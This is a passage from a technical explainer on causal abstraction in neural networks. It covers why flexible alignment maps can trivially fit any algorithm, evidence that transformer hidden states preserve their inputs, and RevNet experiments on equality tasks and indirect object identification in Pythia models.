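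GPT-style transformers consist of such blocks, so any state at their last layer is reachable from some state at every earlier layer. If some last-layer state makes the model output a given answer, then some state at each earlier layer does too. This result depends on the normalisation and the added $x$. Jiang and Haghtalab also show that neither standard attention nor a two-layer perceptron with common activation functions is almost always surjective by itself.

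The last layer can fail to be strictly surjective because it usually has far fewer neurons than there are tokens to choose from. Suppose it has a single neuron $h$ and gives three tokens the scores $-h$, $0$ and $h$. The middle token can at best tie with the other two, and only at $h = 0$. The theorem requires strict surjectivity because a single state cannot hold more than one mixture. Such tokens exist in real models, but they are rare. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, found some in 13 of 150 public language and translation models, and the affected tokens were very infrequent.

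The construction depends on states that the network never reaches. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that, in ordinary experiments too, a wide range of intervention methods often push hidden states outside the network's natural distribution, and that such states can activate hidden circuits and give misleading confirmation.

The construction still works if swapped states must stay close to natural ones. In the two-bit network, we could write (1.005, 1) instead of (14, 1), and (0.007, 0) instead of (16, 0). In general, we can start from (1, 1) when the answer should be 1 and from (0, 0) when it should be 0, then add $0.001 \times (4k' + k + 1)$ to the first number. The twelve recombined states are then all different, each lies within 0.015 of a natural state, and every answer is still right.

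### How much of the input must a state preserve?

An alignment map can't match the algorithm if the hidden state lacks the information it needs, however freely the map can change that state. Suppose we replace the first neuron of the two-bit network with a constant, so that the hidden state is $(0, a \oplus b)$. The network still computes XOR, but the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) now share a state, and so do (0, 1) and (1, 0). As sources, (0, 0) and (1, 1) should give opposite answers for every base, because their first bits differ. But they produce the same hidden state, so the network gives the same answer for both, and one of the two must be wrong. The same is true of (0, 1) and (1, 0), so every alignment map gets exactly 8 of the 16 base-source pairs right.

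Some inputs can share a state without doing any harm. Let $g(x, u)$ be the algorithm's answer on the base input $x$ when an intervention sets $v$ to $u$. Two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ may share a hidden state if

$$v(x_1) = v(x_2) \quad\text{and}\quad g(x_1, u) = g(x_2, u) \text{ for every } u.$$

The first equation makes them interchangeable as sources, and the second as bases. For example, if we add a third input bit that neither the two-bit network nor its algorithm uses, the eight inputs produce only four hidden states. The layer is then no longer input-injective, but the same map still gets all 64 base–source pairs right.

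The definition of abstraction is a little stricter than IIA about the first equation. Sutter and colleagues point out in *Parasite Features* that the answers must match and the inserted coordinates must also contain enough information to predict the variable's value. They assume that transformers meet this second requirement because transformers are injective.

In the hand-built equality network, inputs that share a state always agree on $L$ and $R$, so the algorithm with those two variables still matches perfectly. The algorithm that copies the first item does worse, because the state doesn't identify the first two items when they match. If they match in the source, the map can't recover the item to copy. If they match in the base, it can't recover the second item, with which the algorithm compares the copied one. In either case the best possible map is right half the time. Only a quarter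 of all swaps avoid both problems, so the highest possible IIA is

$$\tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac34 \times \tfrac12 = 62.5\%,$$

even if the map can be any invertible function.

A claim about every algorithm thus requires the hidden state to preserve the whole input, even though a particular algorithm may need only part of it. Consider an algorithm that copies the whole input into $v$, gives the usual answer if $v$ equals the input, and gives a different answer otherwise. If two inputs produce the same hidden state at the layer that holds $v$, swapping their states changes nothing. The network still gives its usual answer, but the algorithm gives a different one. One such collision rules out this algorithm at that layer, so whether the theorem covers every algorithm depends on whether real networks give different inputs different hidden states.

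## Do transformers preserve their inputs in their hidden states?

If weights and activations have unlimited precision, transformers almost always give different prompts different hidden states. Researchers have compared billions of pairs of prompts in trained models at normal precision and found no collisions (pairs with exactly the same state). Some collisions must exist on a real computer, at least for long prompts when only a single token's state is compared, but they are probably far too rare to stop the triviality construction.

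### One position or the whole layer

The triviality construction requires that a whole layer's activations, taken over all token positions, identify the input. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random initial weights has this property with probability one. In their result, if two prompts differ at some position, their hidden states differ at that position too. For example, "cats chase mice" and "dogs chase mice" have different states at the first word, though their states at "mice" could still be the same.

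Nikolaou and colleagues proved that in decoder-only transformers, where each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, the last token's state in the final layer almost surely identifies the whole prompt. They also proved that training preserves this property. The same is true of any earlier layer taken as a whole, because if two prompts produced the same activations throughout layer 5, for example, the remaining layers would turn them into the same final state.

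Whether a single position in an earlier layer preserves the input needs a separate argument, which matters for work such as *Parasite Features* that intervenes on one position. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) proves that, at each layer, either some pair of prompts gives the last token the same state whatever the weights are, or this happens only for exceptional weights. The embedding layer is an example of the first case. Before any attention, the vector for "mice" depends only on that word and its position, so the two example prompts share it.

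### Why collisions need exceptional weights

A single neuron that computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ from two inputs, each 0 or 1, has four possible values: $0$, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_1 + w_2$. Two of these are equal only if $w_1 = 0$, $w_2 = 0$, $w_1 = w_2$ or $w_1 = -w_2$. Each condition describes a line in the plane of possible weights, and a line has no area. So if we draw the weights from a normal distribution, the probability that two different inputs give the same value is zero. In a space with more dimensions, a set with no volume has measure zero.

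The same reasoning works for a transformer because its computations are real-analytic, which means that near every point they equal a convergent power series. Polynomials, exponentials, softmax and layer normalisation all have this property, and combining them preserves it. For two prompts $s$ and $s'$, let

$$D(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $r$ is the last token's state. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. It is therefore enough to find one choice of weights that separates the two prompts, because almost every other choice then separates them too.

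Nikolaou and colleagues give such a choice for every pair. If the prompts end in different tokens, we can set all the attention and feed-forward weights to zero, so that the embeddings pass through unchanged, and give the two tokens different embeddings. If the prompts have different lengths, we can do the same with different position vectors. If the prompts differ only at an earlier token, one attention head can make the last position attend almost entirely to the first mismatch and copy information about the token there. There are finitely many prompts up to any fixed length, so there are finitely many pairs, and the union of finitely many sets of measure zero has measure zero.

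Some weights do not preserve the input. If two tokens have exactly the same embedding, for example, swapping one for the other does not change the hidden states. Random initialisation has zero probability of producing such weights, but training might, so ruling that out needs a separate proof.

One step of gradient descent moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the error and $\eta$ is the step size. This could create collisions if it flattened a region of weight space onto the exceptional set. The determinant of the step's derivative measures how much the step stretches or shrinks volume, and wherever it isn't zero, the step can't flatten a region. The determinant is also real-analytic, so we again need only one point where it isn't zero. Nikolaou and colleagues use the point where every weight is zero. From the eigenvalues they find there, the determinant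 works out as

$$(1 - \eta^2\lVert u\rVert^2)^d,$$

where $d$ is the width of the hidden state and $u$ is the difference between a uniform distribution over tokens and the correct one. The length of $u$ is always less than 1, so the determinant is positive for any step size between 0 and 1. Random initial weights therefore still have probability zero of reaching the exceptional set after any fixed number of steps, however the trainer chooses the batches of data.

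Von Strauss extends this to Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, but warns that the proof doesn't cover clipped gradients, clipped weights or low-precision updates. These are common in practice, so the theorem applies to an idealised version of training. Whether a particular trained model has collisions is partly an empirical question.

### Networks that can merge inputs

The proof fails for the ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$, which has a corner at zero and is therefore not real-analytic. In the hand-built equality network, which uses ReLU, the first two neurons are $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. Both are zero on (0, 0) and on (1, 1). Almost any small change to the weights would separate these two inputs if we removed the maximum. But with the maximum in place, we can change the neurons to $\max(0, 0.99x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, 0.99x_2 - x_1)$, and both are still zero on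 the two inputs. About a quarter of all small random changes to the four weights leave the inputs merged, so the weights that produce these collisions fill a nonzero volume of weight space.

Few current language models have this problem. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek, and all use real-analytic activation functions instead of ReLU. Even in a transformer with ReLUs, each block adds its output to its input, so the input still gets through when every ReLU in the block outputs zero. Von Strauss places such transformers slightly outside the formal result. Plain feed-forward networks, which researchers often use for small tests of causal abstraction, don't add the input back in this way, so we need to check them for collisions directly.

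### Different prompts and different vectors

A transformer can give every prompt a different hidden state even if some of its operations map different vectors to the same output. For example, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of its input, so it gives the same result for (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4).

Here is a block with a single number as its state:

$$g(x) = x - w\tanh(x).$$

With $w = 2$, the block maps −1.915, 0 and 1.915 (to three decimals) to 0, and for every $w$ above 1 it maps some different numbers to the same output. Now suppose the only possible inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Two of them, $x$ and $y$, have the same output only if $w = (x - y)/(\tanh x - \tanh y)$. There are six pairs, so this happens for at most six values of $w$. The block is therefore injective on these four inputs for almost every $w$, even though it is not invertible on all numbers when $w > 1$. Prompts up to a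 given length also form a finite list.

The theorems about prompts don't cover recombined states. This matters when an algorithm has variables in several layers, because the triviality proof then requires states written at one layer to remain distinguishable at the next. We can usually avoid the problem by choosing which states to write. In the example with $w = 2$, at most three numbers lead to any given output, which leaves almost the whole line to choose from. More generally, if the layers in between compute a real-analytic function that isn't constant, only a set of measure zero leads to any particular later state. We can then pick the written states one at a time so that no two lead to the same later state.

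### Searching trained models for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues collected 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, Python code and The Pile, a mixed text collection. They computed the last token's state for each prompt at each layer and compared all pairs, about five billion. The models included three sizes of GPT-2, three of Gemma 3 and the six in the table below. They counted two states as a collision if the straight-line distance between them was below 0.000001, and they found no collisions in any model at any layer. The table gives the smallest distance between two states.

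| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Phi-4 (14B), 4-bit weights | 0.010 | 1.025 | 8.759 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 4-bit weights | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

The last-layer figures are rough. Elsewhere in the same paper, the smallest distance is 1.274 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.136 for Mistral-7B. The distances grow with depth largely because the states themselves get longer in deeper layers. When von Strauss divided the distances by the average length of the states, the results stayed roughly stable from layer to layer.

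The closest pairs in Llama and Mistral were pieces of Python code that differed only in a few line breaks at the end. To search similar prompts more thoroughly, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts with the closest states and extended each with every token in the vocabulary in turn. For Gemma 3-1B, this gave more than 343 billion pairs, again without a collision.

Another test used 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia, each followed by "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word is always "dog", so a model doesn't need the passage to predict it. The last token's states still differed between prompts by at least 3.494 in the final layer of Mistral-7B and 6.227 in that of Llama-3.1-8B. The states therefore kept some information about text that made no difference to the predicted word, and a triviality construction can exploit this kind of information.

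These searches are good evidence that collisions are not common, but they could easily miss rare ones. If one pair in a trillion collided, a random sample of five billion pairs would have about a 0.5% chance of containing a collision.

### Recovering the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote an algorithm, SipIt, that reconstructs a prompt from its hidden states. It needs the model's weights and the states at every position of one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps this token and tries candidates for the second position, and so on. For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, this takes at most $TV$ attempts, and far fewer in practice because SipIt uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first.

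On GPT-2 Small, SipIt exactly recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, including ten made of random tokens. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with 3,890 seconds when it tried candidates in random order. An adapted version of HardPrompts, an older gradient-based method, took 6,133 seconds and recovered none. In a separate test on 150 prompts of 100 tokens, SipIt again recovered every prompt, averaging 107 to 146 seconds depending on the type of text. Recovery took only slightly longer from deep layers than from early ones.

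The search takes longer when the vocabulary is larger. With 4-bit weights and prompts of ten tokens, the search averaged 112 seconds for Mistral-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and 549 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 128,000. SipIt recovered every prompt after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

These results confirm that a whole layer identifies the prompt, which the triviality construction needs. They don't show that anyone can recover a prompt from the last token's state alone. The injectivity theorem implies this is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

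### What rounding does

Computers store activations with limited precision, and rounding can merge two states that are close together. Let $m$ be the smallest distance between any two states in a set. Von Strauss proves that the states stay distinct if each moves by less than $m/2$. This limit is exact, because two states at distance $m$ meet in the middle if each moves by $m/2$ towards the other. SipIt tolerates errors up to a similar limit, half the smallest distance between the states of competing tokens.

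If we round each of $d$ coordinates to the nearest multiple of $\delta$, a state moves by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$. Rounding therefore can't cause a collision when

$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 coordinates, so a step smaller than $m/64$ is sufficient, though larger steps may also do no harm.

Von Strauss drew prompts from a pool of 100,000 film reviews and web texts and recorded the last token's states in Llama 3 and Qwen models. The models ran in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three significant digits. No two prompts produced states that matched in every bit. There were still no such collisions after he rounded the stored states to 8 bits per coordinate. At 4 bits, which leaves at most 16 values per coordinate, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in deeper layers.

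This rounding is harsh because Von Strauss set the step size for a whole layer from its largest activation, so one unusually large value made the rounding coarser for every coordinate. He also rounded the states after the model had run, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model computes with 4-bit activations throughout.

Rounding the weights changes the function that the model computes but doesn't directly merge its states. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions with 8-bit or 4-bit weights. They write that rounding the weights more than doubles the smallest distance between states, but with 4-bit weights their figures support this only for Phi-4-mini. For Llama-3.1-8B, the distance rose from 1.274 to 2.281, which is less than double.

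### Long prompts

A counting argument proves that one token's hidden state cannot be different for every prompt. In 16-bit arithmetic, each of the 4,096 coordinates in Llama-3.1-8B has at most $2^{16}$ values, so there are at most $2^{65{,}536}$ possible states. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, a little less than $2^{17}$. Once prompts reach 3,863 tokens, which is far below the maximum length Llama 3.1 accepts, there are more possible prompts than states, so some prompts must share a state.

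This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes real numbers. The argument also doesn't apply to a whole layer, because each extra token adds 4,096 coordinates. Nearly all of the prompts in the count are meaningless strings of tokens, so the argument shows little about text that people write.

In experiments, longer prompts don't seem to crowd the states together. In GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3-1B, the smallest distance between states rose with prompt length at first, then levelled off. Von Strauss tested prompts of 16 to 512 tokens and found that the distances were fairly stable relative to the states' norms.

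Another of his measures, the distance between two states divided by the number of positions at which their prompts differ, did fall as prompts got longer. He takes the decline to mean that long prompts bring a model closer to losing information. But the measure uses random pairs of texts, which differ at most positions. Doubling the length roughly doubles the number of differences, so the ratio would fall even if the distances stayed the same. A better test would change one token in a long prompt and measure how far the state moves.

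### Rare collisions and tiny gaps

A transformer could be "nearly injective" in two senses. A few prompts might have exactly the same hidden state, or all prompts might have distinct states, some of them extremely close together. The two cases have different consequences for the triviality construction.

A single exact collision breaks the claim that every algorithm fits the network, but it barely affects the measured accuracy. Suppose 1% of inputs share a state with another input, and we draw the base and the source at random. The chance that at least one of them is in this 1% is $1 - 0.99^2$, or about 2%. The alignment map can handle all the other swaps as before, so it can still reach an IIA of at least 98% for an algorithm with one intermediate variable. Collisions seriously weaken the construction only if they are common and remove information that the algorithm needs, as in the two-bit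 network with a constant first neuron.

In exact arithmetic, a lookup table can distinguish two hidden states even if they differ by only a billionth. But such tiny gaps matter once the map has limited precision or must be reasonably smooth. The two closest states in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B are about 0.001 apart, so a map that gives them coordinates one unit apart has to stretch the space between them about a thousandfold. The triviality theorem allows any amount of stretching, but a map trained on a limited number of examples may not learn to stretch the space that much.

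## Can the maps that the proof promises be learned from data?

Some of these maps can be learned. Sutter and colleagues trained maps that matched simple algorithms to networks almost perfectly and also worked on examples outside their training data. Maps trained for language models with random weights worked too. But the accuracy of the maps for one algorithm stayed near chance, and a map for a language model with random weights stopped working when the test sentences contained new names.

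### A map that gradient descent can train

The map in the proof is an enormous lookup table. To search for a map by gradient descent, we need a function with adjustable weights, and we also need its exact inverse to turn the swapped coordinates back into a hidden state. Sutter and colleagues used a reversible residual network (RevNet), a design from 2017. Each block of a RevNet splits a vector into two halves, $u$ and $w$, and computes

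$$u' = u + F(w), \qquad w' = w + G(u'),$$

where $F$ and $G$ are small neural networks. Subtracting in the opposite order undoes the block:

$$w = w' - G(u'), \qquad u = u' - F(w).$$

A RevNet block can be inverted even if $F$ and $G$ have no inverses. For example, if $F(w) = w^2$ and $G$ is always zero, the block maps (1, 2) to (5, 2), and subtracting $2^2$ from 5 recovers the 1. Adding blocks or widening $F$ and $G$ makes the map more flexible. But a RevNet is continuous, while the map in the proof may jump between neighbouring states, so a RevNet may need very steep slopes to approximate it.

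Sutter and colleagues compared RevNets with orthogonal maps and the identity map. For the identity map, they picked neurons one at a time, based on how much each reduced the error.

### Results on hierarchical equality

In their version of the task, each of the four items is a vector of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons until it was more than 99% accurate, then froze it. For each algorithm, they trained maps on 1.28 million swaps and tested them on 10,000 others. They used ten random seeds for the main comparison of the three kinds of map and focused on the best run, which makes sense when the question is whether a good map exists. They used five seeds to test how complex a map needs to be, including on untrained networks.

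Orthogonal maps gave much the same pattern as the original DAS experiments. IIA fell substantially at the third layer, both for the algorithm with $L$ and $R$ and for the one with only $L$. With a RevNet of ten blocks, IIA was close to perfect at all three layers. From the orthogonal results alone, a researcher might conclude that the network works with these variables early on and has merged them into the answer by layer 3. The RevNet's IIA would be the same whether the third layer stores the variables in a non-linear form or the RevNet recomputes them from whatever the layer still holds about the input.

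A network with random weights helps separate these explanations because it has learned nothing about equality. The most complex RevNets still reached more than 80% IIA on such a network, where chance is about 50%, so the map must be doing most of the comparison. As training went on, simpler maps reached increasingly high IIA, presumably because the network was doing more of the comparison itself.

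Sutter and colleagues also tested networks whose algorithm they had chosen in advance. Here the input has three pairs of items. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ record whether the first, second and third pairs match. The task is to compute

$$(A \text{ and } B) \text{ or } (B \text{ and } C) \;=\; B \text{ and } (A \text{ or } C).$$

The two sides suggest two algorithms with different intermediate variables. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to keep the left-hand algorithm's variables in fixed neurons of its second layer, and another to do the same for the right-hand algorithm. At that layer, identity and orthogonal maps gave perfect IIA for the algorithm that training had built in. The other algorithm reached only about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With RevNets as the maps, this gap almost disappeared in the first network and completely in the second, so the scores no longer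 showed which algorithm training had built into each network.

### Results on language models

The second main test used indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which a language model completes sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to". The right answer is "Anna". The algorithm records in one intermediate variable whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other person's name, so changing the variable changes the answer. Sutter and colleagues counted only the two names as possible answers, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

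The experiments used Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Pythia is a family of open language models with saved copies from throughout training. The maps acted on a middle layer, where each swap replaced half of the coordinates. They were trained for two passes over a million swaps.

Only the two larger models learned the task, but RevNets aligned the algorithm with randomly initialised models of all four sizes. Sutter and colleagues report an IIA of 100% for the random models.

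As the 410M model trained, less flexible maps became sufficient for high IIA. The model began to do the task at around step 3,000. A RevNet with eight blocks had near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. One with four blocks did almost as well but dipped at step 1,000, when the model may be predicting common words and mostly ignoring the context. RevNets with one or two blocks reached perfect IIA only later in training. Orthogonal maps came close to perfect IIA only for the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

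Intuitively, Sutter and colleagues take this last pattern as evidence that the trained model stores the variable linearly, but they say that they can't justify this formally. They also found that the IIA of orthogonal maps was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may itself supply part of the solution.

### How can a model that fails the task score 100%?

The triviality theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover random models. The assumption matters when an input is swapped with itself, because no map can then correct a wrong answer.

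Most swaps involve two different inputs, however, and the map can then write a new state that produces the right answer. Suppose there are $n$ inputs, the network gets a share $a$ of them right, and we test all $n^2$ pairs. Only $n$ pairs use the same input twice, and the network fails on $(1-a)n$ of these. If the theorem's other assumptions hold, the best possible IIA is

$$1 - \frac{(1-a)n}{n^2} = 1 - \frac{1-a}{n}.$$

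With four inputs and a network that gets all of them wrong, this is 75%. With 1,000 inputs and a network that guesses, it is 99.95%. A test on randomly chosen pairs would rarely include one of the impossible cases. We therefore learn almost nothing from IIA about whether the network can do the task, and have to measure its ordinary accuracy separately, as Sutter and colleagues did.

### Copying the first item

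In the trained equality network, the algorithm that copies the first item stayed near 50% IIA with every kind of map Sutter and colleagues used. They expected that the network broke one of the theorem's assumptions, so they looked more closely.

The RevNet's IIA never exceeded 55% even on its 1.28 million training swaps, so overfitting was not the problem. When trained on only 1,000 swaps, the RevNet reached more than 99% on them. The researchers concluded that it could memorise a small set of swaps but was too small for the complicated function that the full set required.

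Sutter and colleagues computed the hidden states of 1.28 million random inputs, repeated this with ten seeds, and found no two that were the same. This is weak evidence that the states keep the information about the first item, because the inputs are vectors of real numbers. A layer that discarded one of the 16 dimensions would map infinitely many inputs to the same state, but two random inputs would still almost never share a state.

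The first layer gives a better argument against missing information as the cause. Sutter and colleagues define its hidden state as the input multiplied by a 16-by-16 matrix. This multiplication loses no information unless the matrix's determinant is exactly zero, which is very unlikely in a trained network. The maps failed at this layer too, so something else is probably the cause there, but missing information could still explain the failures at layers 2 and 3.

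The information does seem hard to extract. The table gives the approximate smallest distance between any two inputs, or between their hidden states, averaged over ten seeds.

| | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same $L$ and same $R$ | 0.085 | 0.00057 | 0.00045 | 0.00033 |
| Different $L$ or different $R$ | 0.16 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.015 |

The second distance is about twice the first in the input and about 45 times the first by layer 3. The network has squeezed together inputs that differ only in ways that don't matter for its task, such as the identity of the first item. Sutter and colleagues also saw some alignment with the copying algorithm during the first half of training, especially at layer 3, but it faded in the second half. We would expect this if training gradually made the first item harder to read.

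When RevNets wrote states into the same three layers for the other two algorithms, the network almost always output the right answer, so writing the answer is probably not the obstacle.

The copying algorithm also requires the map to handle a more complex variable. $L$ and $R$ have two values each, while the first item is four real numbers. After a swap, the map has to compute whether the source's first item equals the base's second item, but the network never compares items from different inputs. All the algorithms that reached high IIA in these experiments had two-valued variables. Copying was the only one with a variable that takes more than two values, so we can't tell whether it failed because of what this network discards or because such variables are difficult in general.

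### Small models that got worse with training

For the 31M and 70M Pythia models, RevNets aligned better with random weights than with fully trained ones. This is odd if alignment is a sign of what a model has learned, though neither model ever learned the IOI task.

The hidden states are again unlikely to be missing information, because Nikolaou and colleagues proved that gradient descent almost surely keeps different prompts distinguishable, at least in exact arithmetic. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the information became harder to extract because small models "saturate" late in training. The models' hidden states then point in increasingly similar directions, so the differences between prompts become small compared with what the states have in common.

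Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) confirm in *PolyPythias* that small Pythia models deteriorate. They trained nine new copies of each of five small models, using different random seeds. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, accuracy on standard benchmarks fell for every size except 410M, and it fell most for the smallest models. Sutter and colleagues don't report reduced alignment for the 160M model, which also declined, so saturation may have to be severe before it reduces alignment.

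Saturation could also make answers harder to produce. Researchers attribute saturation to a mismatch between a small hidden state and the very large number of words a model must choose among, which is a problem on the output side. We could distinguish the two explanations by training a RevNet classifier to read the variable from the middle layer, then separately searching for middle-layer states that produce each name. Sutter and colleagues report no such test.

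### Names the map has never seen

In the main IOI experiment, no sentence appeared in both the training and test data, but the same names did. A map could therefore learn what to do for each name separately. To check this, Sutter and colleagues trained maps for the 410M model on one set of names and tested them on another, with no names in common.

For the randomly initialised model, even complex maps failed on the new names, but for the fully trained model, the RevNet still had perfect IIA and the orthogonal map did reasonably well. The paper's main text reports only that the maps fail to generalise to new names, which makes the failure sound more general than the detailed results show.

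This doesn't contradict the theorem, by which a single map could cover both sets of names. But in the random model, examples with some of the names probably aren't enough to find that map. This may be more because the map has trouble writing new names than because it has trouble reading them. Pythia has one vector for each token as an input and a separate vector for scoring it as an output. Before training, these are independent random vectors. Learning how to make the model output "Anna" therefore doesn't help the map make it output "Maria", even if the map can read "Maria" perfectly well from the hidden state.

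Reading may also be a problem, because a random model has no general way to mark that the giver's name matches the first name in the sentence. The map may therefore have to learn to recognise each name.

Training removes much of this difficulty. A model that can do the task can already find a name in the sentence and produce it as the answer. The map then only has to change which of the two names the model picks, and the same change may work for every name. The test with unseen names separates the trained model from the random one more clearly than the other experiments do, but it is a single test on one model size and one task.

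### When a search fails

A failed search doesn't prove that no map can be learned. For the small Pythia models, IIA often stayed low for a long time and then rose suddenly. Training lasted about 7,800 steps (two million swaps in batches of 256). With the random 31M model, the training error was flat from about step 4,000 to step 6,000 before it dropped, so someone who had stopped at step 5,000 would have reported a failure. The two smallest models also needed higher numerical precision and a learning rate ten times larger.

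Sutter and colleagues also repeated the IOI experiment on five of the retrained 410M models. The seed 4 model never learned the task. The seed 3 model did, but they couldn't find a good map for it. That failure is hard to classify because they suspected that they hadn't tuned the search enough.

Van der Wal and colleagues give a reason to suspect the model instead. Of all their runs, only seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model had unusual final accuracy. These were also the only runs in which the error spiked during training. If two of five seeds are unusual and two fail, they would be the same two by chance one time in ten. That is suggestive, but it doesn't show what was wrong with seed 3, or whether a longer search would have found a map.

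### Were the maps hard to find?

Sutter and colleagues present their experiments as evidence that the theorem has practical consequences. Geiger and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson in their paper on computational explanation. They write that the interventions were "strikingly difficult" to identify and that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn them.

This is wrong as a general description of the experiments. RevNets learned maps for both algorithms with equality variables, for both algorithms in the task with three pairs, and for IOI. The tests used swaps that weren't in the training data. All the Pythia experiments together took only about 30 hours on one graphics processor, including tuning.

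Geiger and colleagues are right about the copying algorithm. A map exists for it if the theorem's assumptions hold, but the RevNet couldn't fit its training data. The unseen-names test also supports them, because the map for the random model depended on having seen the names. The sudden late improvements and the special settings for small models show that the search for a map can be difficult even when it succeeds.

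The theorem covers every algorithm that fits into the network, but these experiments tried only six, so they don't show that a map can be learned for every such algorithm. The five successes do show that a high IIA from a flexible map can be misleading in practice, even on new examples of a familiar kind.

Misleading maps can also be less flexible than a RevNet. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues trained a rotation, followed by a linear change to just two coordinates, to make a language model follow an invented grammar rule in which a male subject takes "is" and a female subject takes "are". The model doesn't follow this rule in normal use, but the trained map produced the effect strongly on unseen test sentences.

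## What does it mean for later layers to use information?

A hidden state stores every variable that is readable from it. A stored variable is extractable if a function of a limited kind, such as a linear classifier, can read it. Later layers use the variable if their computation depends on it. In the two-bit network, whose hidden state is $(k, a \oplus b)$, the variable $b$ is extractable from the first neuron, but the network doesn't use that neuron.

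Later layers can't use a variable that the state doesn't store, but they can use one that a particular probe fails to extract. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that what probes can read differs from what affects the prediction in image transformers that count objects. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from the objects' tokens, yet patching those tokens no longer affected the prediction. In middle layers, patching them flipped the prediction even though probes recovered little about the count. A language model can also fail to use an answer that it stores. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), when the model chose a wrong answer from about 50 candidates, a linear probe on the final layer found the right one 73.9% of the time.

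To say that a network uses some information, we therefore need to test whether its later layers depend on that information. Researchers use at least four such tests, which can give different results for the same network. Below, $F(h)$ is the probability distribution over answers that the remaining layers produce from the hidden state $h$.

### States that the remaining layers treat alike

Two hidden states are equivalent if the remaining layers give the same output for both. "Output" can mean the whole distribution or just the chosen answer:

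$$F(h) = F(h') \qquad\text{or}\qquad \arg\max F(h) = \arg\max F(h').$$

Information is unused if it only distinguishes equivalent states. In the two-bit network, (1, 1) and (14, 1) are equivalent, so the difference in the first neuron's value is unused.

The two versions differ greatly for language models. If the model chooses "dog" after each of the passages that ended in "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", their final states are all equivalent by chosen answer, but their distributions almost certainly differ. The last step multiplies the state by a matrix with one row per token, and when there are more tokens than coordinates, almost every such matrix gives different states different distributions. If equivalent states must have exactly equal distributions, almost every difference between prompts counts as used.

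We could ignore small differences in probability, but then equivalence no longer sorts states into separate groups. A state may be close enough to two others to count as equivalent to both, even though those two are too far apart to be equivalent to each other.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found that trained models come close to having such groups anyway. They took the last token's state after the first layer for two prompts, $A$ and $B$, and moved from one to the other in small steps, $A + \alpha(B - A)$. For unrelated prompts, the final layer's output barely changed near either end and jumped in between. The jump was sharper in larger models and after more training, while in models with random weights the output changed almost evenly. In one small model, hundreds or thousands of internal gates switched sign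 during a move with only one such jump, so many internal changes can make little difference to the output. The pattern held for several families of models but not for Gemma.

### Directions that later layers ignore

If the next computation multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W$, a direction $v$ is in the null space of $W$ when

$$Wv = 0, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad W(h + v) = Wh.$$

The two-bit network reads its state with $W = (0, 1)$, so $v = (1, 0)$ is a null direction. In a transformer, each block adds its output to its input, so a direction that one block ignores still reaches the next block. We have to check every later computation that reads the state before calling the direction unused.

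A small change to a matrix can also remove its exact null directions. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.001) has none, though its output barely depends on the second coordinate. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) therefore uses an approximate null space, the directions in which a learned matrix retains little energy.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* extends the idea from one matrix to all the remaining layers. For a set of states $X$, the behavioural null space is

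$$\mathcal{N}(F, X) = \{v : F(x + v) = F(x) \text{ for every } x \in X\}.$$

If a change counts as null whenever it leaves the chosen answer the same on every natural state, the null changes need not form a vector space. In the two-bit network, the second neuron is always 0 or 1 on natural states, and the threshold is 0.5. Adding 0.2 to that neuron therefore never changes the answer, but adding 0.6 does. So the change (0, 0.2) is null, but three times that change is not.

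The Jacobian gives a graded test. It is the matrix $J_h$ of derivatives that predicts how a small change $v$ in the state changes the scores of all tokens, $\Delta z \approx J_h v$. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, combine it with the probabilities $p$ that the model assigns to the tokens:

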